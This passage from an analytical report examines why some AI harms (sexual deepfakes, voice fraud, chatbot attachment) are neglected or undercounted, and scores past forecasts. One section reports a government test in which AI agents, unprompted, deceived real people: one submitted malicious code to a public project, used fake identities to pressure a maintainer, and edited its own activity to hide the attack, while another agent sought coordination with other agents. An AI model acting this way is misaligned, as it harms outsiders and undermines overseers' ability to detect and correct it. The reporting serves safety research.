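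The same conditions can create false alarms. Suppose two billion people use a video site, and each year one in 100,000 of them takes up an extremist cause for reasons unrelated to the site. That makes 20,000 new extremists a year, many of whom will have watched recommended videos beforehand. A reporter could tell a convincing story blaming the recommendations for any of these cases. Similarly, smartphones spread at about the same time as many other changes, any of which will appear to match a rise in teenage sadness.

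A comparison group would help to correct both kinds of error, but few teenagers are unaffected by social media, and those few tend to be unusual in other ways. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, applies to a whole age group at once, so it could reveal collective effects that experiments on individuals miss. But that also leaves no Australians of the same age who are exempt, so researchers will have to compare those under the ban with older teenagers or with children in other countries.

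## Visibility: which harms researchers, companies and databases notice

The effects of a social media feed are hard to see because they are small for each person and spread over millions. Other harms are obvious to the victim but to hardly anyone else. A girl whose classmate has made a fake nude of her may know exactly what happened, while security researchers, the company whose model he used and the editors of incident databases never hear of it.

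Visibility, meaning how easily people notice a harm, affects which harms forecasters and researchers prepare for. It also affects which cases companies, reporters and database editors record after harms occur.

### What deepfake researchers prepared for

Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Most came from major conferences and journals in machine learning, computer vision and signal processing. Forty-nine, including surveys and studies of watermarking, addressed no particular threat. The table shows the other 389 by threat. Its last column covers the 13 most widely cited benchmarks, shared sets of test cases that researchers use to compare methods.

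| Threat | Papers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fake videos of public figures | 276 (71%) | 10 |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 (29%) | 3 |
| Sexual images of private people, made by peers | 1 | 0 |
| Fakes that spread through private messages | 1 | 0 |
| Fakes in live calls and streams | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the 111 papers on voices analyse finished recordings, so they are less relevant to telephone scams than they appear. A father who hears what sounds like his daughter needs to know within seconds, over a poor line, whether the voice is fake. None of the papers was mainly about detecting fakes under those conditions.

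The label "public figures" is imprecise because several of the ten video benchmarks use paid actors. A detector that recognizes face-swaps of actors might also recognize one in a pornographic video of a student. But Raza found no paper in which detectors trained on these benchmarks were tested on sexual images made by peers.

### Why the research stayed with public figures

Raza attributes the pattern partly to benchmarks. When researchers test a new detector on an established benchmark, reviewers can compare its score with earlier ones. A graduate student who builds a new test from scam calls has to justify the test before anyone will consider the result. The early datasets showed the faces of celebrities and actors, and later ones used the same format, so papers of the same kind remained the easiest to publish.

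Data was also more available for public figures, who appear in hours of footage that researchers can collect and share. Researchers can't circulate sexual images of unwilling people without wronging them again, and they can't lawfully collect AI-made sexual images of children at all. Phone companies and the police hold the recordings of scam calls. Deepfakes of public figures are therefore the easiest to study, though they have relatively few victims.

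Raza's last reason is that dramatic single cases attract more attention than common ones. One fake video of a head of state can lead to international news coverage, hearings and calls for research proposals. The public mostly learns about fake nudes and voice scams from totals in periodic reports by charities and the police.

South Korea's school cases are a partial exception because they became international news in August 2024. But Raza's collection has only one paper on peer-made sexual images, and it dates from 2025. Publicity may not change research much when there is no benchmark and no lawful data, although papers also take time to appear. Raza inferred all three reasons from the pattern of publications, without interviewing researchers or reviewers, so the paper can't show which matters most.

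Software assigned each paper in the count to a threat using keywords in its title and abstract, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Raza resolved ties in favour of the neglected threats, which reduced the risk of exaggerating their neglect. Even if every doubtful label had wrongly favoured public figures, their share would still be about half.

A more serious limitation is that the collection includes few papers from conferences on computer security or human-computer interaction, where researchers more often study victims and platforms. A victim of a fake nude already knows that the image is fake. She mainly needs someone to remove it and stop it from spreading, and the count would leave out most research on that. Raza's figures are good evidence that specialists in detection neglected these harms, but not that every field did.

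### Who takes part in forecasting

Forecasts depend on who makes them. Brundage and colleagues brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism for their 2018 report, and its scenarios closely match those fields. The list doesn't include the study of sexual abuse or of how people relate to machines. The report recommended that future discussions "expand the range of stakeholders and domain experts".

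Developers also tend to notice the risks they encounter in their work. Rao and colleagues found that the documentation for one video-generating model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. This could refer to a scam, an election fake or a fake nude, so it doesn't make clear what to prevent. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook misuse because it depends on human behaviour, which is hard to predict. They acknowledge that their comparison of developers and researchers left out users, affected communities and civil society groups.

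Newer panels are larger but still consist of specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. About 68 percent of the panel were men, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America.

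Experts qualified for the panel if they had at least two years in a relevant position, such as at an AI laboratory, a policy institute or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. A counsellor with ten years' experience helping victims of image-based abuse would not have qualified on that experience alone. The panel judged AI users and the people affected by AI systems to be the most vulnerable to the risks, but neither group had seats reserved for it.

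The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Sexual abuse is not on this list, but the experts had not necessarily forgotten it. The top level of the severity scale began at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a harm that humiliates many people one at a time is hard to place on such a scale.

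The scale covered ten areas, including financial loss, infrastructure, democratic norms and privacy, but had no category specifically for psychological harm. A rater worried about attachment to chatbots would have had to record it under another heading. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine security harms reaching the thresholds than gradual social ones. A panel of counsellors, teachers and victims might have ranked the risks differently, but nobody asked such a panel the same questions, so the size of any difference is unknown.

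### Whether forecasters heard the warnings about abuse

By the end of 2019, forecasters could have learned about sexual deepfakes from Citron's work, Ayyub's account of what had happened to her, and Deeptrace's count of pornographic videos. Newspapers had also covered the subject. In 2020 Gosse and Burkell, two media researchers at Western University in Canada, found that news articles presented deepfakes as a problem in four ways: they were too easy to make and spread, they created false beliefs, they undermined politics, and they were used as sexual content without consent.

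The 2018 report and later surveys and research programmes seem to have given less weight to warnings about abuse than to warnings about politics. One explanation is that the people who set security priorities didn't regard abuse of women as a security problem, or didn't regard the people reporting it as experts.

A rival explanation is that forecasters heard the warnings but saw nothing they could do about them. Security specialists are used to looking for technical defences against an adversary, but when a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate, there is no network to secure or hostile organization to watch. The remedies seem to lie with schools, courts and social media companies. Raza discusses a similar view, that fake nudes and voice scams are mainly social problems that machine-learning research can't solve, and rejects it because AI tools have greatly increased their scale.

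The rival explanation, that researchers lacked lawful data, works fairly well for detection research. Without such data, even a detection specialist who took the problem very seriously could not have built a benchmark of fake nudes in the usual way.

In the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered policy as well as technology, Brundage and colleagues proposed that researchers assess the risks of a new capability before deciding how much to publish. They pointed out that trained models and tutorials let less skilled people reproduce a result, whereas a vague description does not. They also suggested offering some capabilities only through a central service, which could limit use and ban malicious customers. They gave software that imitates a particular person's voice as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full.

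They could have made the same case about software that puts a particular person's face or body into a sexual image. By 2018 it was too late to hold back the first face-swapping code, but the open image models that made nudification services cheap were still years away. A warning that year could have influenced how developers released those models. Restricting them would have had drawbacks, because less openness also slows research and hinders legitimate uses, as Brundage and colleagues noted.

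Brundage and colleagues had forecast that criminals would use cloned voices in scams. A criminal who wants money is a familiar adversary, and detecting a fake voice during a call is a clear technical task. If researchers neglected sexual deepfakes only because the warnings gave them nothing to work on, they should have worked on live voice scams. Yet Raza's collection contains no paper mainly about live detection. The shortage of recordings and benchmarks explains this better than a shortage of useful warnings.

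Warnings about attachment to chatbots were harder to act on at first. Turkle described how people might come to prefer machines, but a company could not have turned her book directly into a test for a product to pass. OpenAI eventually wrote tests for emotional reliance, and its models improved on them, so measuring and reducing it was possible once the company made it a priority.

On balance, the evidence suggests that forecasters knew about abuse but gave it too little weight, though a lack of usable data also hindered one group of researchers. This judgement is based on their published work, and drafts or workshop minutes could show whether they discussed abuse and dropped it for a good reason.

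### What companies tell investors

Companies can often see more of what their products do than outsiders can, but they seldom have to tell the public. An exception is American securities law, which requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a share.

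In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well the risks companies disclose match the harms that occur. They combined the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor into a list of 9,001 incidents since 2016, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

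In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. In one filing before these incidents and one after, Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors about the type of risk involved in the chatbot case but not the type involved in the Turkish case.

In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), as in the Turkish case, no company involved disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In another 845, a company disclosed the risk both before and after. Companies added the risk afterwards in 99 cases and dropped it in seven. They reported the incident itself in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

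Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors, malfunctions and security flaws. They did so for only 2 percent of harms to social systems, such as damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

The overall share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But the share for harms to social systems has hardly changed, and was still 96 percent from 2024 onwards.

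Companies don't seem to have learned about AI risks mainly from their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of risk. The company had been involved in an incident of that type during the previous year in only 6 percent of them. Most companies started disclosing after the release of ChatGPT, when AI was widely discussed, which suggests that they disclosed the risks people associated with AI in general.

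The 2 percent figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of harms to social systems fell from 98 to 58 percent, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to public information. But the undisclosed share of system failures stayed at 33 percent.

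The study also provides little information about deepfakes and scams. Malicious use accounts for 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the 1,901, largely because many reports of misuse don't name a company that provided or deployed the system. OpenAI is also missing because it wasn't registered with the SEC, even though Alphabet was the only registered company with more incidents.

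### Why harm to outsiders stays out of a company's accounts

Injuring someone is a financial risk for a company when that person can make it pay, for example through a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales. Tesla has good reason to warn investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance software, and it had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents. People can also complain or seek compensation when a company violates their privacy. But when false information spreads through a society, hardly anyone can show a personal loss large enough to sue over.

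Suppose a faulty product will cost its maker $10 million in refunds. Scammers also use the product to take $200 million from strangers, and there is a 1 percent chance that a court will make the company repay the victims. The company's expected cost from the scams is $2 million, so its risk managers would treat the refunds as five times as large a risk, even though the scams do twenty times as much damage. Honest, competent managers could do this because investors can expect to lose more from the refunds.

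Fraud is an example of this problem. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 42 percent of the fraud incidents in the study. Many of these incidents involved outsiders misusing a product, for example to run deepfake scam ads on Facebook. The victims lose the money, and Section 230 largely shields the platforms from liability.

Having to pay for a harm can change what a company does. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement over Facebook's use of face recognition in Illinois, and eight months later the company shut the system down. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this and similar changes to pressure from courts, regulators and the press rather than to the disclosures themselves.

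Companies don't report every harm they notice in their filings. Filings are written for investors, and a harm that is serious for its victims may be too small to affect the value of a company like Alphabet. Staff may also know about harms that the company hasn't disclosed, as Instagram's researchers knew about harm to teenage girls' body image before Haugen released their work. When a filing omits a risk, the company may not have known about the harm, or it may have known and expected no significant cost. Allmendinger and colleagues could not distinguish between these cases because they had no data on what the incidents cost the companies.

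### How private harms drop out of the record

If companies don't report a harm, the public record depends mostly on the press. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

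A fake nude of a schoolgirl may never be recorded in an AI incident database. If boys share it in an encrypted group chat, she may never find out about it. If she does, she may delete the messages because she can't bear to look at them, and her parents may ask everyone to keep quiet to protect her. Her school may record the case as bullying and not mention AI. If a local newspaper covers the case, it may do so in a language that few of the database's contributors read.

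A fake video of a political candidate is easy to notice because it is posted in public, campaign staff look for such videos, and fact-checkers write about them as part of their job. The candidate also gains by exposing the video, whereas a girl shown in a fake picture may suffer more if people hear about it.

Fraud victims may also be too ashamed to tell anyone. Even when they report the fraud to the authorities, the statistics may not show that AI was involved. Raza notes that the FBI's earlier reports included voice-clone fraud in the totals for business email fraud without counting it separately.

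The press prefers sudden events. Mengesha and colleagues also expect the filters to favour harms that are new and clearly caused by AI, and whose victims speak English and have the means to be heard. If a credit-scoring system penalized people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language, the harm would probably go unrecorded. The researchers inferred this from how the databases work and did not measure how many cases each filter removes.

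Databases can also overcount new kinds of harm. Reporters may not cover the thousandth case of a familiar harm, but they may cover the first death linked to a chatbot for months, through the lawsuit, the hearings and the trial. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count later stories about the same death as separate incidents.

### How reporting rates can reverse a ranking

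A harm is recorded only if it passes all six filters, so modest differences at each one produce a large difference in the record. Suppose a private harm has a 30 percent chance of passing each filter and a public harm has an 80 percent chance. About 0.07 percent of private harms (0.3^6) would be recorded, compared with about 26 percent of public harms (0.8^6). A public harm would therefore be about 360 times as likely to be recorded.

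The table applies these invented rates to two kinds of deepfake. In the second year, the number of fake nudes doubles, but reporters lose interest, so the chance that someone reports a case falls from 30 to 10 percent. The other five filters stay the same.

| Harm | Actual cases | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes of pupils, year 1 | 50,000 | 0.073% | 36 |
| Fake videos of candidates, year 1 | 200 | 26% | 52 |
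| Fake nudes of pupils, year 2 | 100,000 | 0.024% | 24 |
| Fake videos of candidates, year 2 | 200 | 26% | 52 |

In the first year there are 250 times as many fake nudes as fake videos of candidates, but the database has more records of the videos. In the second year the database records a third fewer fake nudes, while the actual number of fake nudes doubles. Someone who used the database to plan would conclude that fake nudes were the smaller problem and were becoming less common.

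Dividing the number of records for each harm by the share of its cases that were recorded would correct the ranking, but the database can't supply that share because it has no information about the cases it missed. A survey like Thorn's could provide a rough estimate. Even a range of 20,000 to 100,000 cases in the first year would be enough to show that fake nudes were far more common than fake videos of candidates.

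## Testing the explanation on warnings that came true and disasters that have not happened

Demand, cost, ordinary use, delay and visibility fit the histories of deepfakes, chatbots and social media feeds. But people who know how a story ended can usually find reasons why it had to end that way. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People tended to overestimate the likelihood of the ending they had heard, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

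A fairer test starts from a date before a harm spread, uses only what people knew then, and follows fixed rules. If the explanation is right, a deliberate harm should become common when many people want to commit it, a single success is enough for them, and they can afford it and need no special skill. An ordinary-use harm should become common when a popular product can cause it without misuse. Delay and visibility don't affect how often a harm happens, but they should predict how late it is recorded.

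| Case and cut-off date | Demand and cost | Ordinary use? | Slow or hidden? | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, end of 2019 | Many people want sexual images, which are getting cheaper to make; political liars already have cheap methods | No | Sexual abuse is often hidden | More sexual abuse than election fraud | Correct |
| Chatbots, end of 2021 | Many people want company; propagandists struggle to reach people | Yes, for attachment | Attachment is slow and private | Attachment spreads more than covert persuasion | Correct, but the amount of harm is disputed |
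| Recommender systems, end of 2012 | Feeds are free and popular | Yes, for both compulsive use and radicalization | Both are slow and hard to trace | Both spread | Failure: could not tell which would matter more |
| Voice and video fraud, end of 2018 | Many criminals want money; cloning is getting cheaper | No | Victims usually notice the loss | Fraud spreads once cloning is cheap | Correct |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks, early 2024 | Many people want to attack, but they already have good tools | No | The use of AI is often hidden | AI adds little | Failure: marked rise in autumn 2026 |
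| Mass-casualty biological attack, end of 2025 | Very few people want one, and it is difficult | No | An attack would be obvious | None in most years | Untested |

Three predictions were correct, two failed, and one can't be scored yet. But the five factors were drawn from the deepfake, chatbot and recommender cases, so those cases are a poor test of the factors. The other three cases produced one success, one failure, and a prediction that follows from almost any theory, since nobody expects a biological catastrophe in a typical year. This is too little evidence to show that the five factors can predict harms.

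The explanation failed on recommenders because compulsive use and radicalization looked alike in 2012. Both could result from using a feed as the company offered it, and both would take years to appear. A forecaster could have judged compulsive use more likely by noticing that companies tuned their feeds to increase use, but none of the five factors covers what a company tunes its product to do.

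Whether the prediction about cyberattacks fails depends on the cut-off date for the evidence. In early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed research published before December 2025, found that criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI in their operations. A prediction based on the evidence available at the end of 2025 would have been correct. Someone who knows the outcome can therefore improve the score by choosing the date.

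If a predicted harm doesn't appear, a defender of the prediction can always say that the harm is slow or hidden. To rule out this excuse, a forecaster has to name in advance the survey or record that should show the harm, and the year by which it should appear there.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that criminals would use AI to impersonate people, and criminals now do. The best-known case became public in early 2024. A finance employee at Arup, a British engineering company, at first suspected a scam, but then joined a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. The call seemed to remove the employee's doubts, and the employee authorized transfers totaling $25 million.

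Arup lost about as much as 1,900 families would if each lost $13,000 to a voice-cloning scam, as in the case on Atherton's list. Raza notes that scams on families still make up a larger share of reported incidents.

Total losses from fraud with synthetic media are uncertain. Raza puts reported losses "in the billions" of dollars, citing the FBI's annual reports on internet crime. The FBI's total for all internet crime was $16.6 billion in 2024, including about $2.8 billion from business email fraud, so billions in a single year from synthetic media alone would be a large share. Victims also often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. Raza relies more on the number of complaints that mention synthetic media, which has grown more than tenfold over the years with data. Some of that growth may come from people becoming quicker to suspect AI.

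The forecast probably came true because the crime was familiar. Scammers already impersonated bosses and grandchildren by email and telephone, so their motive was clear, and a single success was enough for them.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 24 November 2026). The attackers use programs that let an AI model carry out much of an intrusion by itself. Developers originally built such programs to help organizations test their own defences. Attackers run them on cheap open models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

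On 5 December the FBI issued a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The FBI says attackers have run such campaigns around the world since at least October, including against governments and police forces. It describes software that makes decisions faster than a person could, quickly changes requests that fail, and combines several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a system.

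These attacks fit the cost argument. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The agency also found that the attacks exploited weaknesses that were not new, and that the programs did not let attackers do anything they typically couldn't have done without them.

This helps explain why the prediction from early 2024 failed. It was based on what attackers were able to do, but AI mainly changed how much of it they could do. A criminal who knows how to look for an unprotected server may have time to check a hundred companies by hand. With an automated agent he can check a hundred thousand, so he will find victims who were previously safe only because nobody had checked them.

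The evidence has gaps. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" but gave no count. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies or the people responsible. The US cybersecurity agency CISA spoke only of "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools.

Some of the rise may also reflect attacks becoming easier to detect. Unlike AI-written phishing emails, the new programs produce noticeable bursts of traffic, and Artex sometimes includes its own name in its requests. The NCSC warns that later programs may be harder to detect. If so, recorded attacks could fall while the real number rises.

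The warning came true later than many people expected. Most respondents to the survey cited in the 2018 report expected attacks using AI within a year, but the rise that the NCSC describes began more than eight years after the report. Some attackers may well have used AI earlier without anyone noticing.

### An AI agent that attacked a real software project

Researchers had also warned that an AI agent might, without being told to, deceive people to complete a task. This kind of deception was "largely theoretical" until recently, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, one of AISI's tests produced an example.

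AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access turned on and the developers' anti-hacking safeguards turned off. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

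In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

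AISI's choices contributed to this behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond the exercise, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with the correct instructions.

The agent may also have treated the maintainers as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the exercise in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A mistaken belief about the simulation therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks.

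How rare the behaviour seems depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar, so neither figure predicts how often agents will misbehave in ordinary work.

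Demand can't explain the attack on the software project, because no person wanted it. The agent was pursuing the task AISI had set, so the case resembles a harm from ordinary use, although the public doesn't use these models with the safeguards off.

### Biological misuse and loss of control

No known biological attack with mass casualties has involved AI. Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether AI is making one easier. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Early trials found that people using AI did little or no better than people using only the internet, but these trials were small and used older models. A later trial found that AI helped substantially with tasks that stood in for the steps of acquiring a weapon.

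Laws and safety concerns keep researchers from testing the full process. Besides knowledge, an attacker needs equipment, restricted materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much these requirements would hold back a novice. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others consider it implausible. The scoring table omits loss of control because demand and cost concern people who choose to do harm, and loss of control could happen without anyone wanting it.

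Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Their review concluded that the systems of 2025 were not capable enough to undermine human control.

AISI's July test offers newer evidence on all three conditions. The agents showed a harmful tendency by deceiving real people without being told to, and AISI had given them the opportunity by leaving internet access on. Their abilities, however, fell well short. The maintainer saw through the fake identities, no agent tried to break out of its isolated test environment, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun three days before that alert, and AISI noticed it only because general security monitoring flagged an unusual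 data transfer.

### Whether the harm is only late

A disaster that hasn't happened may still happen. Warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, seemed exaggerated for years before they came true.

This argument is stronger for some harms than for others. In the cost model, attacks by a few powerful actors may not occur until the cost has fallen a long way, then quickly become common. Biological attacks could follow this pattern, because the need for skill and materials still holds people back. Election deepfakes are less likely to, because forgers could already make similar fakes without AI for a few hundred dollars, so cheaper tools remove no major obstacle.

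Raza says the strongest objection to redirecting deepfake research is that the harm may only be delayed, and accepts that the 2028 elections may differ from those of 2024. But Raza argues that a possible future harm shouldn't get most of the field's effort while larger present harms get little.

People can defend any warning indefinitely by saying that the harm has not happened yet. A warning is easier to judge if it includes a date or a sign that should appear before the harm. Someone worried about biological attacks could predict, for example, that by 2028 novices with AI will do as well as trained students on harmless laboratory tasks. If novices in trials kept getting no benefit from increasingly capable models, the warning would lose support without anyone having to wait for an attack.

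### Whether precautions prevented the harm

People may also have avoided a disaster because they took the warning seriously. Raza considers this explanation for the lack of an election catastrophe in 2024 and gives three reasons to doubt that research on detection prevented one:

- People caught the known fakes, mostly without detection software. Users and journalists identified an Indonesian video that brought the late president Suharto back to life, fact-checkers flagged the Slovak recording, and reporters and investigators traced the New Hampshire robocall.
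- The major platforms' transparency reports for 2024 don't show that they used deepfake detectors widely enough to protect several national elections.
- No published record shows fakes that detectors suppressed and that would otherwise have caused the catastrophe.

The evidence about who caught the fakes and what the platforms used is fairly convincing, but it covers only detection software and leaves out other precautions. The journalists and fact-checkers who caught the fakes had heard years of warnings, which may have made them quicker to suspect a deepfake. The demand for a record of suppressed fakes is also too strict, because a forger who gives up for fear of getting caught never makes a fake to suppress.

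Such a record sometimes exists. In the July test, the malicious code and the maintainer's refusal are both documented, so human review almost certainly stopped the attack. The NCSC says that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. That doesn't count the attacks that good practice did stop, but an agency could estimate their number by comparing organizations that follow its advice with similar ones that don't.

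AI systems without safeguards allow a rough test of whether companies' filters are all that has prevented a biological attack. Users can remove the protections from open models, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialized biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. If the filters were the only obstacle, someone might have used these unprotected systems to carry out an attack. The absence of any known attack suggests that other obstacles matter too, or that very few people try. But the unprotected systems may also have been too weak to help, in which case the test provides little evidence about the filters on the strongest models.

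### Whether a rare catastrophe outweighs frequent harms

Whether a rare catastrophe outweighs a frequent harm depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a type of fraud costs $2 billion every year, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $10 billion a year, which is more than the fraud costs. If the chance is 1 percent, its expected cost is $1 billion a year, which is less.

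A quiet record corrects a bad estimate of that probability very slowly. One simple way to update an estimate of 1 percent is to treat it as if it came from one catastrophe in 100 years of experience. Each further quiet year then adds one year to the total. If the original estimate was 1 in N, the new estimate after n quiet years is:

**estimate = 1 / (N + n)**

This is the standard result in Bayesian statistics for a belief that follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and N − 1.

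| Quiet years | Estimate that began at 10% a year | Estimate that began at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.91% |
| 30 | 2.5% | 0.77% |
| 90 | 1% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Ten years without a disaster halve the 10 percent estimate of the yearly chance, but it takes 100 years to halve the 1 percent estimate. Someone with firmer evidence for the original estimate should lower it more slowly. Another approach is to ask when a run without a disaster becomes too long to attribute to luck. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, a run of 29 years has less than a 5 percent chance of happening. If it is 1 percent, the run must last 299 years to be that unlikely.

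Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same from year to year. With AI it probably doesn't, because models keep improving. Ten years without a disaster with weak models are little evidence about the next year with a strong one, so even the slow correction in the table may be too fast. But defences may improve too.

A common reply is that this kind of arithmetic can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion has an expected cost of $100 million, and nobody can check that probability. The lack of a catastrophe can't disprove so small a probability, but that is no reason to believe it. The estimate needs other evidence, such as trials of what novices can do or the record of similar accidents.

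The expected cost also doesn't show where money would do the most good. Suppose a government has $10 million to spend. If spending it on fraud prevention cut the fraud by 1 percent, that would save $20 million a year. Spending it on the catastrophe with a 1 percent yearly chance would save an average of $100 million a year if it cut the risk by a tenth, but only $1 million if it cut the risk by a thousandth. A large tail risk deserves money when there is good reason to think the money will reduce it.

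### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took further measures specific to AI. The top of the survey's severity scale included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

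The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. In that future, all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

These figures are averages, so a minority of high estimates can raise them a lot. If 80 out of 100 experts said 3 percent and the other 20 said 40 percent, the average would be 10.4 percent, even though most of them thought a catastrophe very unlikely. The experts also had to rely on judgement, because they had no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

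Unlike many warnings, the survey has a deadline and thresholds, so the end of 2030 will provide a partial check, though a weak one for any single risk. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year, and by the formula above, five years without the event would lower that estimate only to 1.9 percent.

Taken together, the 18 risks allow a better test. If each had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of five years without any catastrophe would be 0.9^18, or about 15 percent, so that outcome would count against the experts' estimates. But the risks overlap, since one cyberattack could involve both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If either all 18 happened or none did, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 90 percent, and that outcome would be almost no evidence against the estimates. The true figure is somewhere in between, so anyone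 using the survey as a test should first estimate how much the risks overlap.

Someone would also have to decide in advance what counts as a catastrophe. AI-assisted fraud that cost the world $20 billion a year would add up to $100 billion in five years, without any single event that people would call a catastrophe. A court or a statistics office could measure such losses, but deciding whether democratic norms had collapsed would require a judge whom both sides accept. And if governments take new precautions, reaching 2030 without a catastrophe won't test the forecast that assumed no new precautions, although it would still be evidence about the forecast that assumed cost-effective ones.

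Harms at the middle levels of severity could provide an earlier check on the experts' estimates for catastrophes, because they should occur more often. The experts spread their probabilities over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Suppose their answers implied ten serious but not catastrophic harms by the end of 2028. If independent reviewers found only two, the estimates for catastrophes would probably be too high as well, and if they found thirty, those estimates might be too low.

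## How threat modelling should change

Large AI companies already model some threats before they release a new system. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers may therefore overlook harms that the companies leave out of their frameworks.

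### What the frameworks track

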